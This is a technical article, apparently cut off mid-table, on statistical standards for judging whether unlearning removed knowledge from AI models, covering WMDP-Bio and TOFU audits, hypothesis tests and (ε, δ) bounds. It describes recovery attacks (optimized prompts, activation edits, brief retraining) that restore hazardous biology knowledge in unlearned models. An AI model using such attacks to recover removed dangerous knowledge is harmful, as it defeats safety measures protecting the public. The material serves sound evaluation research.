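# Statistical definitions of successful knowledge recovery from an unlearned model

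## Unlearning audits and the statistics they use

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer holds certain knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it when a person demands the deletion of personal data, when training text turns out to infringe a copyright, or when a model has learned information that could help someone build a weapon. An unlearning audit checks whether the knowledge is gone by trying to recover it. The audit produces a score, and someone must then decide whether that score means the knowledge was still in the model.

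Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, examined a version of the language model Zephyr-7B after an attempt to remove its dangerous biological knowledge. Before unlearning, the model answered 64.4% of questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test. The unlearned model scored 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained the unlearned model on five examples, and its score rose to 62.4%.

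Accounts of the case differ on where the five examples came from. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, place them in the retain set, the material a model is supposed to keep. The original paper places them in the forget set, the material it is supposed to forget, and reports a separate run in which ten retain-set examples brought the score to 61.6%. The difference matters because the model could learn something from forget-set text. Still, five short texts can hardly contain the answers to the roughly 410 extra questions the model got right.

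*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (November 2026) lists ways researchers still readily recover supposedly forgotten facts, including translation, adversarial prompts and brief retraining on text from other domains.

### Removal and suppression

The strict definition of unlearning compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on only the remaining data. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different models. Unlearning is approximate if the distance between the two distributions, on a stated measure, is within a fixed tolerance. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this guarantee. Most papers use it more loosely, for almost anything that stops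 a model from showing certain knowledge. One practical reason is that retraining a large language model is generally infeasible and outside auditors have no access to the developer's data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal one fact at a time. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Suppose history had gone differently and the year were 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and in which a model stores what it has learned) should come out no differently in that other world, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete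 if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. A model that has forgotten the founding year can still rule out the Middle Ages.

Suppression is the weaker outcome, in which the information stays in the weights but the model stops showing it. The simplest example is a model with an added instruction not to answer. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model as three parts: one that prepares the input, the network itself, and one that turns the network's output into text. If a developer alters only the first or last part, an auditor with full access can restore the original and recover the information immediately. Methods that retrain the network are harder to judge because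 the weights have changed and nobody can directly read what they still contain. Ordinary questioning does not establish that the information is gone either. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that a model may pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the target information when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role.

### Recovery attacks

Auditors use recovery attacks, which try to make an unlearned model show the removed knowledge. Prompt attacks change only the input, for instance by putting a string of text found by automated search before each question. Activation attacks leave the weights alone and alter the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Further-training attacks change the weights by training the unlearned model on additional examples.

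Łucki and colleagues tried all three on three versions of Zephyr-7B. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method in the opening case, disturbs the model's activations when a text is about the forbidden subject. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains the model away from the unwanted answers. The third version had only ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio in percent; the original model scored 64.4.

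| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Optimized text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing a direction from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Further training on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

RMU does worse than refusal training under all three attacks. NPO resists them better than either, though it reduced the model's general ability more than RMU did. The 64.7 in the table is higher than the original model's score by only about four questions.

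Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if at least one method recovers "significant accuracy", either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge. They don't give a numerical threshold for "significant". The result for RMU is clear without one, but the verdict on NPO, whose accuracy rises from 29.5% to the mid-forties, could depend on where the threshold is set.

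### WMDP-Bio and TOFU

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe in *The WMDP Benchmark* and which cost more than $200,000 to build. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, written by academics and technical consultants and checked by at least two experts from different organizations. Publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous, so the benchmark uses a proxy: questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues regard a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. A high score does not mean a model is unsafe, since it may be unable to put the pieces together. The audit above counts whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer,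 so a refusal in words does not hide its choice.

A model learns the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests during its original training, from an unknown number of documents. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by using invented facts. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each. Experimenters first train a model on all 200 profiles. For Llama-2-7B, one of the models used, this raised a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98. The experimenters then apply unlearning to 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and check that the model still knows the rest. Because they control every exposure to these facts, they can also train a comparison model on only the remaining authors, so that it has never been trained on the forget set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU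 as the de facto test bed for unlearning in language models.

That control has a drawback, because unlearning may look more robust on TOFU than it is on the knowledge people actually want removed. Deeb and Roger attacked unlearned models by training them on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others. For knowledge from the original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same treatment. They repeated the experiment with invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training, as with TOFU's fictional writers. For two of the three unlearning methods, the figure fell below 35%. They had only one such dataset, so the result may not be general. WMDP-Bio has a more realistic target but no clean comparison model. Yoon and colleagues would not call it a test of unlearning, because it specifies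 no set of training data to delete and measures only whether a capability has declined.

### Testing one score against guessing

Suppose an auditor asks an unlearned model 157 four-option questions and it answers 50 correctly, or 31.8%. (The 50 is invented, but 157 is the size of the test sets that Deeb and Roger use.) The auditor then has to determine whether the score reflects any remaining knowledge of the subject or only lucky guesses.

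A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, the claim it presumes true until the data are too unlikely under it. Here the null hypothesis is that the model guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right on each question independently of the others. Guessing gives 39.25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(157 × 0.25 × 0.75), about 5.4. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption in the calculation, is true. Only high scores suggest knowledge, so "extreme" means 50 or more:

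p = Σ C(157, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(157−k), summed over k from 50 to 157, ≈ 0.032.

C(157, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the model gets right. A guessing model would do this well about once in 31 tries.

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below a chosen significance level, such as 0.05. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that this level is part of the study design and must be set before anyone sees the data, whereas the p-value is a result. With 157 questions and a level of 0.05, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis of guessing at 49 or more correct answers, so 50 is enough.

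The test can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a rejection when the model was guessing. With this cut-off, that happens for 4.7% of guessing models, rather than exactly 5%, because the number of correct answers must be whole. A missed detection is a failure to reject when the model does know something. Power is the probability of avoiding a missed detection, and it depends on how much the model knows. If the model's true accuracy is 35%, power is about 86%. If its true accuracy is 30%, the average for a model that knows one answer in fifteen and guesses the rest, power drops to about 40%.

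A confidence interval is the range of true accuracies that the data do not rule out at a chosen level. If all the assumptions hold, 95% intervals will contain the true accuracy 95% of the time. For a score of 50 out of 157, the 95% interval runs from just under 25% to just under 40%. It includes 25%, even though the test rejected guessing, because the interval splits its 5% error between the two ends while the test assigns all of it to high scores. A result this close to the threshold should carry little weight. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, describes a p-value near 0.05 as only weak evidence when taken by itself.

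The calculation that gives p = 0.032 assumes the model was guessing, so the result is not a 3.2% chance that it was. If 90 of 100 unlearned models only guess and the other ten have a true accuracy of 35%, the test will flag about four of the 90 and about nine of the ten. Roughly a third of the flagged models are therefore only guessing, even though every flagged model has a p-value below 0.05.

The p-value also does not measure how much the model knows. The same 31.8% accuracy on all 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio would give a p-value below one in a million, even though the model would know no more per question. A large p-value does not show that the knowledge is gone, either. A model with 45 correct answers out of 157 has p = 0.17, which is consistent with guessing but fits a true accuracy of 30% somewhat better. Mistaking a large p-value for evidence of forgetting is easy in unlearning, where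 people hope to find no remaining knowledge. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is itself a p-value. The null hypothesis is that the unlearned model responds to the forget set in the same way as a model never trained on it, and Maini and colleagues read a high value as strong forgetting.

The 2024 case shows how little a test against guessing can decide. Before any attack, the unlearned model scored 29.9% on 1,273 questions, or about 380 correct answers, and the p-value against guessing was below one in ten thousand. Either some of the knowledge was still accessible without an attack, or a model without the knowledge can beat 25% on these questions, for instance by spotting clues in the wording of the options. After the five examples, the score was 62.4%, which guessing can't explain, but the p-value doesn't show where the correct answers came from. Feng and colleagues name two possible sources: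 text that the unlearned model failed to forget, and information that the attack itself brought in, which would be fresh learning. Deciding whether a higher score after an attack counts as recovered knowledge therefore requires a comparison with something other than guessing.

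## Which claim the audit presumes true

Deeb and Roger define removal as zero mutual information, I(U(θ); Y), between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y. This quantity is defined over many possible worlds, each with its own answer and its own trained model. An auditor has one world and usually one model, so nobody can compute it directly for a real system, and Deeb and Roger estimate it from accuracy instead. If the mutual information is zero, no attack on the weights can find the right answer more often than guessing would, because the attacker has no other source of information about it. An attack that beats guessing on facts nobody could infer from general knowledge therefore disproves removal.

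Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts accuracy into a minimum amount of information. The answer to a question with four equally likely options carries 2 bits. If an attack answers a fraction a of such questions correctly, the weights hold at least

2 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3

bits per question, where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). An accuracy of 60% means at least 0.4 bits, 30% means at least 0.009 bits, and 25% gives a minimum of zero. A better attack might extract more from the same weights, so Deeb and Roger say only that accuracy near chance makes the mutual information "probably low".

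To run a test, the auditor must choose one of four null hypotheses. In the table, a is the true accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack, a₀ is the floor (the score expected from a model without the knowledge), and τ is the tolerance (the largest recovery above the floor that the auditor will accept). P_U, P_R and P_O are the probability distributions of the unlearned, never-trained and original models over repeated training runs, and d is a measure of distance between distributions.

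| Name | Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing null | a ≤ 0.25 | The model does better than guessing |
| Equality null | P_U = P_R | The unlearned model differs from a never-trained one |
| Relative null | d(P_U, P_R) ≤ d(P_U, P_O) | The unlearned model is closer to the original |
| Tolerance null | a − a₀ ≥ τ | Any recovery is smaller than the tolerance |

Zero mutual information is a weaker claim than the equality null and a stronger one than the guessing null. If the unlearned weights have the same distribution as those of a model never trained on the fact, they carry no information about it, and every attack therefore scores at the level of guessing. Neither implication holds in reverse. A network with random weights carries no information about the World Health Organization, but it does not resemble a model trained without that fact, which can still write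 English. And a model can score 25%, the level of guessing, under one attack and 60% under the next, so a guessing-level score on one attack does not show that the weights carry no information.

In practice, the guessing null comes closest to Deeb and Roger's definition because the auditor can test it on a single model. The equality null concerns distributions of models, and any one model is only a single draw. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) points out that training with or without certain data can produce identical parameters, so nobody can prove unlearning by inspecting the weights alone.

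Only the tolerance null presumes that unlearning failed. With any of the other three, an auditor who finds nothing leaves the developer's claim standing.

### Counting a non-significant result as success

TOFU's forget quality is the best-known test of the equality null. For each question about a forgotten author, the experimenters compute a truth ratio:

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(correct answer)^(1/length).

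The ratio compares the probabilities the model gives to several altered, false answers with the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. An exponent adjusts each probability for the answer's length in tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes). A low ratio means the model gives the true answer more probability than the false ones. The experimenters then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model never trained on the data to be forgotten. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of one model's ratios fall below some value and only 40% of the other's do, D is at least 0.2. The test's p-value is called the forget quality.

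Maini and colleagues did check that the test can notice something. They wanted, and report, low p-values on the forget set when they compared a never-trained model with the original, which had forgotten nothing. That shows the test can detect a complete failure. Its power against partial forgetting is a different matter, and it depends on the number of questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives a convenient approximation for n questions:

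p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²).

TOFU's three standard tasks have 40, 200 and 400 questions. With the same gap of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 on the smallest task, 0.0007 on the middle one and 0.0000002 on the largest.

Several papers treat a p-value of 0.05 as the threshold for passing. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a p-value above 0.05 as successful unlearning, and *GUARD* (2025) describes a higher p-value as support for the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. But with only 40 questions, the data would also be compatible with many other hypotheses.

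Results from a recent paper show how misleading this can be. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and rotates its activations away from the forbidden material when a question resembles it. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, forget quality was 0.77 for the 40-question task, which the paper describes as clearing the threshold by a wide margin, and 0.0014 for the 200-question task. Inverting the approximation gives gaps of about 0.15 and 0.19, respectively. The two p-values differ by a factor of 550, mostly because of the number of questions. A gap of 0.15 over 200 questions would have given a p-value of about 0.02 and failed the method, while a gap of 0.19 over 40 questions would have passed it.

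Turani and colleagues say that the forgotten content stays in the parameters and that their method suppresses it. The model with a forget quality of 0.77 has therefore not lost any of that content by Deeb and Roger's definition. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the score also changes significantly when the reference answers are paraphrased.

*SALMUBench* uses the same rule but has the opposite problem. In it, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) test unlearning in CLIP models, which match images with captions. They invented personal details for 774 synthetic people and trained two models from scratch on about 400 million image-caption pairs. One model's training data also included about 60,000 pairs linking a face to a detail such as a phone number. Every unlearning method starts from that model and should make it resemble the other, clean model on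 the forgotten pairs. The benchmark's ideal outcome for every test is a p-value of 0.05 or more.

The forget set has 30,468 pairs, enough for the tests to detect tiny differences. Among nine unlearning methods, the main results table marks only two scores as statistically indistinguishable from their targets, and both measure general image recognition. Four methods score 0.001 on retrieving the sensitive captions, the same as the clean model to three decimal places, but these scores are not marked. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.003 and also counts as different, although an independently trained model that had never seen the synthetic people scored 0.004.

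As a side check, Selvas-Sala and colleagues also compared 100 synthetic faces with 100 real portraits. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave p = 0.82 with the clean model and p = 0.11 with the other, and they concluded that the synthetic faces are a valid stand-in for real ones. They acknowledge that using 100 images limits the test's power. At that sample size, the test rejects only when the gap reaches about 0.19, and the gap with the second model was 0.17.

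So when a non-significant result counts as success, a developer benefits from using fewer questions. A model whose true accuracy is 35% has about a 14% chance of passing as a guesser on a test of 157 four-option questions. That chance rises to about 69% with 40 questions and falls to practically zero with all 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio. A developer could choose the shorter test without meaning to cheat, because it takes less work to write.

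### One score, two null hypotheses

Suppose an unlearned model answers 27.5% of four-option questions correctly. An auditor could test whether this is significantly above 25% or significantly below 30%. The table gives one-sided p-values for both tests, with the number of correct answers rounded to a whole number.

| Correct answers | Null: accuracy is 25% or less | Null: accuracy is 30% or more |
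|---|---|---|
| 350 of 1,273 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| 43 of 157 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

On the full test, the auditor can reject both hypotheses at the 0.05 level and concludes that the model does better than guessing, but by less than five percentage points. On the short test, the auditor can reject neither, so the model might be guessing or might have an accuracy above 30%.

If success means "not significantly above 25%", the model passes on the short test and fails on the long one, even though its score is the same on both. If success requires evidence that accuracy is below 30%, the results are reversed. The second rule is the sensible one if the audit is meant to show that little knowledge remains, because the model then passes on the longer test, which provides better evidence.

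### Equivalence and non-inferiority

Statisticians have standard tests for showing that a difference is small. These tests are most common in medicine, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one. An ordinary test wouldn't work for this, because a tiny trial would almost always find no significant difference.

An equivalence test starts from the null hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as a tolerance, in one direction or the other:

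a − a₀ ≥ τ or a − a₀ ≤ −τ.

The auditor runs a one-sided test against each half and declares equivalence only after rejecting both. A non-inferiority test drops one half. In a drug trial, it tests only whether the new drug is much worse than the old one. In an unlearning audit, it tests only whether the model knows much more than it should, so the auditor needs to reject only the tolerance null, a − a₀ ≥ τ. Equivalently, the auditor can compute a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the accuracy and check that it lies below a₀ + τ. This limit is about 29.6% for 350 correct answers out of 1,273 and about 34% for 43 out of 157. If the floor is 25%, the longer test supports a claim that recovery is below five percentage points, while the shorter one supports only a claim that it is below about nine.

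One-sided tests ignore scores that are too low, which can also indicate a leak. If a model never picks the correct option, its weights must hold information about which option is correct, at least 0.4 bits per question by Fano's inequality. Selvas-Sala and colleagues found such overshooting in practice. The average similarity between forgotten images and their captions was 0.142 in the clean model, but about 0.02 after unlearning with two of the strongest methods, which also damaged similar associations they were supposed to leave alone. The auditor needs a two-sided test where such overshooting is likely.

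These tests move the burden of proof to the developer, so weak evidence counts against the developer. A false positive now means declaring a model clean when its recovery is at or above the tolerance, and the significance level caps that risk at 5%. With 157 questions, a floor of 25% and a tolerance of five points, a model that only guesses would pass about 38% of the time. Raising that pass rate to 80% takes roughly 500 questions. With a tolerance of two points, it takes about 3,000, more than twice as many as WMDP-Bio contains.

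One objection to this approach is that it can fail a model that has forgotten, only because the test was short. A harder objection is that somebody has to choose the tolerance, and statistics can't determine what it should be. Yoon and colleagues include a tolerance in their general definition of approximate unlearning, but leave its size open and accept several measures of distance. On WMDP-Bio, scoring five percentage points above guessing corresponds to knowing about 85 of the 1,273 answers. That tolerance may be acceptable when the forget set is a novelist's biography, but if it is a list of phone numbers, even one recovered number is a breach for the person concerned, and an average over the list won't show it.

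The auditor also has to set the tolerance before seeing the data. With 350 correct answers, a tolerance of five points gives a pass and one of four points gives a fail, so an auditor who sets it afterwards can choose the result. The floor matters just as much, and it may well be above 25%.

### Comparing distributions with a retrained model

The equality null looks like the most faithful test of unlearning, since unlearning is meant to imitate a never-trained model, one trained without the forget set. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, tried it on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with ten randomly chosen images as the forget set. They applied four simple unlearning methods. They also retrained the classifier from scratch without the ten images, once with half as many training steps and once with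 a different batch size (the number of images processed at a time), so both retrained models are never-trained by any definition.

Ribero and colleagues then compared each of the six with a reference model, also retrained without the ten images. They used several two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. One used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that compares the averages of many features of the two samples. They also tested a relaxed version of equality, which lets the probability of any outcome differ between the two distributions by a factor of up to e^ε. The distributions must be identical when ε = 0, while ε = 0.1 lets the probabilities differ by about 10%.

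The last column of the table gives their alternative, a three-sample test of the relative null. It measures the MMD from the unlearned model to the reference and to the original, and rejects the null if the unlearned model is significantly closer to the original. Each figure in the table is the share of repetitions in which the test rejected its null, at a significance level of 0.05.

| Model | Equality, MMD test | Relaxed equality, ε = 0.1 | Relative null |
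|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Random labels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained with half the steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained with another batch size | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The equality test rejected every model, including the two that had never seen the forgotten images. When relaxed to ε = 0.1, it rejected the validly retrained models more often than those unlearned by pruning, synaptic dampening or random labels. The test was mathematically sound, since retraining with other settings does give a different distribution, but that difference may have nothing to do with the ten forgotten images.

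Both retrained models passed the three-sample test, and three of the four unlearning methods failed it. Ribero and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because they used simplistic versions of the methods. Another of their equality tests, KALE, never rejected pruning, dampening or random labels, even at ε = 0, which they attribute to the test performing badly on the task. An auditor who used only KALE would have found those three methods indistinguishable from retraining, a result that favors the developer.

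Under the relative null, an unlearned model can pass while retaining much of the knowledge it was meant to lose, because it only has to be closer to a never-trained model than to the original. If the original model scores 64% and the never-trained one scores 30%, then by score alone anything below 47% is closer to the never-trained model. An unlearned model at 46% would pass with almost half of the original advantage intact. The null hypothesis also still presumes success, so a small sample favours the developer here too. In addition, a test on outputs cannot detect knowledge that the model retains but no longer shows.

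Ribero and colleagues suggest that a better null hypothesis would be that the unlearned model matches at least one validly retrained model, whatever settings were used for retraining. They call constructing a practical test for this an open problem.

Other researchers have proposed relative criteria that don't require a retrained model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, use the observation that a model's outputs for examples it trained on together are related. They randomly split a set of examples in half and measure the statistical dependence between the outputs for the two halves. By their criterion, unlearning succeeds if the forget set's result is closer to the result for unseen data than to the result for training data. They checked the criterion on retrained models, where they knew the right answer. For one network on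 CIFAR-10, the F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect) was 0.45 to 0.69 with sets of 400 images and about 0.8 with sets of 2,000. A larger network did better at both sizes.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, propose replacing the verdict with an estimate. They object to audits that use membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. Auditors often conclude from a failed attack that the model has forgotten the example, but Sun and colleagues argue that unlearned examples occupy a different region of the model's internal features from examples it was not trained on. They model the features of the forget set as a mixture, with a share ρ that looks unseen and a share 1 − ρ that looks like training data. They report ρ as the amount of forgetting, with a range obtained by resampling the examples to show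 how uncertain it is. The mixture is an awkward assumption, though, because they also argue that unlearned examples resemble neither group.

### The (ε, δ) definition and audits that bound ε

The relaxed equality that Ribero and colleagues tested is a special case of a definition that theorists borrowed from differential privacy, a way of limiting what anyone can learn about one person from a computation on many people's data. An unlearning procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

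P_U(S) ≤ e^ε P_R(S) + δ and P_R(S) ≤ e^ε P_U(S) + δ.

With ε = δ = 0 this is exact unlearning. A small δ allows rare exceptions. Comparing whole models is difficult, so *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a more practical version that compares only a readout, a number that an adversary might compute from the model to tell the two cases apart.

The definition has a direct meaning for an auditor. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, take as the null hypothesis that the model trained without the deleted data. They show that (ε, δ)-unlearning holds exactly when every possible test satisfies

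false-alarm rate + e^ε × missed-detection rate ≥ 1 − δ,

together with the same inequality with the two rates swapped. Put δ = 0 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If ε is 0.1, no test can detect the difference more than 5.5% of the time, which is hardly better than flagging models at random. If ε is 1, the limit is about 14%. If ε is 3, it is 95%, and the guarantee has little practical value.

An experiment can show that ε is large but not that it is small, because another attack might always do better. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) divide the candidate data into batches, pick about half of them at random, train a model on data that includes them, and then apply the unlearning method to them. Using only the unlearned model, the auditor guesses whether each batch was in the training data, abstaining on the doubtful ones. After perfect unlearning,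 half of the guesses would be right on average. The auditor repeats the process and converts any excess over half into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence. The null hypothesis is that ε is no greater than the bound.

For common methods without a guarantee, the bounds were often very large. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested forgetting randomly drawn images from CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 categories, and obtained bounds of 79.5 for gradient ascent on the forget set and 81.5 for further training on the remaining data. A method based on second derivatives reached 142.5. That method has a proof of (ε, δ)-unlearning, but the proof assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks do not have. On a small model trained on Shakespeare, however, the bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17.

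A low bound is only weak evidence that unlearning succeeded, although a high one is strong evidence that it failed. For an algorithm with a valid guarantee, the audit gave a bound of about zero even when the guaranteed ε was 100,000, which is so large that the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Either the algorithm forgets far better than its proof requires or the attack was too weak to detect what remained, and the experiment can't show which. An older auditing method, used for comparison, gave a bound of zero after ten runs even when it made no mistakes, because ten runs leave such wide confidence intervals, and a developer could report that zero as a good result.

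These audits also need many rounds of training and unlearning. For the heuristic methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 rounds to calibrate the attack and ten to evaluate it. That is feasible for small image and text models, but not for an outside auditor with a single copy of a large language model.

### Whether retraining should define success

Some widely used methods may be unable to match a retrained model at all. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider local methods, which use only the forget set to decide how to change the weights. Developers train language models in stages, and Yu and colleagues ask what happens when two models go through the same stages in a different order. Both then unlearn the same data by gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. For linear models with more parameters than data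 points, the difference between their weights after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,

where Δ₀ is the difference before unlearning, I here is the identity matrix, and M depends on the forget set and the step size. Each step multiplies part of the difference by a factor greater than one, so the predictions of the two models move apart exponentially. After enough steps, they cannot both be close to the same retrained model. A method that ignores the order of training therefore cannot reach that target for every model it might receive.

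The proof covers only gradient ascent on linear models, and developers stop gradient ascent early because it soon wrecks a model. Yu and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, training each on four datasets in four different orders. The models diverged from one another within a few unlearning steps under gradient ascent and two gentler methods, one of them NPO. Unlearning was usually slowest when the forget set had come last in training. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by over 20 percentage points more for some orders than for others. The result does not extend to methods that also use the retain set, to certified methods, or to developers who prepare for unlearning during training.

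This undermines the equality null for the methods it does cover. If the unlearned and retrained distributions must differ, the auditor knows the null hypothesis is false before collecting any data. Any non-significant result is then a failure to detect the difference, and forget quality measures how thoroughly the experimenters tested for it.

The case for keeping retraining as the standard is still serious. Yoon and colleagues argue that without it nobody can say what the right score is. A retrained model may give partly correct answers about the forgotten material, so a lower score is not always better, and a model that refuses every question can get a perfect forgetting score and still be quite unlike a retrained one. Their example is a model trained on mathematical reasoning that the developer had no right to use. If the model merely fails on the original problems, it may still have the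 skill it gained from them, and only a comparison with retraining would show whether it should have that skill. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) also argues for a definition based on indistinguishability, partly because developers can design methods to minimize whatever score the auditors use.

Ribero and colleagues' experiment, however, shows that there is no single retrained model for an unlearned model to match, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the target is ill-posed for local methods. Dangerous knowledge raises a simpler problem, because a model retrained without a chosen set of biology papers might learn the same facts from other documents. An unlearned model could then match the retrained one perfectly and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

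Which claim the audit presumes true seems to depend on the reason for unlearning. If a person or publisher demands the removal of particular data, the concern is those data's influence on the model, and the natural standard is retraining without them. If the concern is what the model can do, what matters is how much knowledge remains, and a never-trained model mainly serves to show what score to expect without that knowledge.

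The audit's purpose also affects who should carry the burden of proof. Lin and colleagues model a regulator that can fine a company for failing to delete data. When the outcome is a penalty, it is reasonable to presume compliance until the evidence contradicts it. Their regulator can also order unlearning down to a minimum level of ε, but that level is a parameter of their model and isn't taken from any law. They report that policymakers, including the European Data Protection Board, are looking at how unlearning could fit into the rules on data deletion. In contrast, a developer may want to release a model on the ground that its dangerous knowledge is gone. The tolerance null is appropriate in that case because the developer is making the claim and can usually run a longer test.

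## Scoring above chance on multiple-choice questions

Chance accuracy is a convenient baseline because an auditor can calculate it without training a second model. *WMDP-Bio* questions have four options, so *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) treats an accuracy close to 25% as a sign of successful unlearning. A simple, exact statistical test can check whether a model scores above 25%, but a model can do so without knowing the biology.

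### Exact thresholds

The binomial calculation for 157 questions works for a test of any length. With n questions, the threshold is the smallest number of correct answers that a guessing model would reach no more than 5% of the time. As an accuracy, it is roughly

0.25 + 1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / n) ≈ 0.25 + 0.71/√n,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 5% of a bell curve. The table gives the thresholds for Deeb and Roger's test sets of 157 questions, for the whole of WMDP-Bio, and for an 868-question subset of it.

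| Questions | Approximate threshold | Fewest correct answers that pass | Exact threshold | Share of guessing models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 30.7% | 49 | 31.2% | 4.7% |
| 868 | 27.4% | 239 | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| 1,273 | 27.0% | 345 | 27.1% | 4.6% |

A model with a true accuracy of 30% beats the threshold about 99% of the time on the full benchmark, compared with 40% on the short test. But a long test is just as sensitive to anything else that raises a score by a few points.

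### Answering without the question

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, about 17 standard deviations above the average for guessing, without any knowledge of biology. They also showed three language models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends before the benchmark was published, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

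Models can also score above chance on other multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the answer options from three well-known benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than always choosing the most common correct letter would. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Adding options doesn't solve the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that, without the image or the question, a model reached 51% accuracy on a visual test with ten options per question.

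### Models that hardly saw the material

O'Brien and colleagues also trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove the relevant biology. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data. Their weak filter did the same for the main data, but in the last stage of training it kept documents with two or more terms if a classifier rated them harmless. A third model had the same design and amount of training but used unfiltered data. The table gives the models' accuracy on WMDP-Bio before any attack. "Shortcut questions" are the 405 that all three options-only models got right, and "robust questions" are the other 868.

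| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
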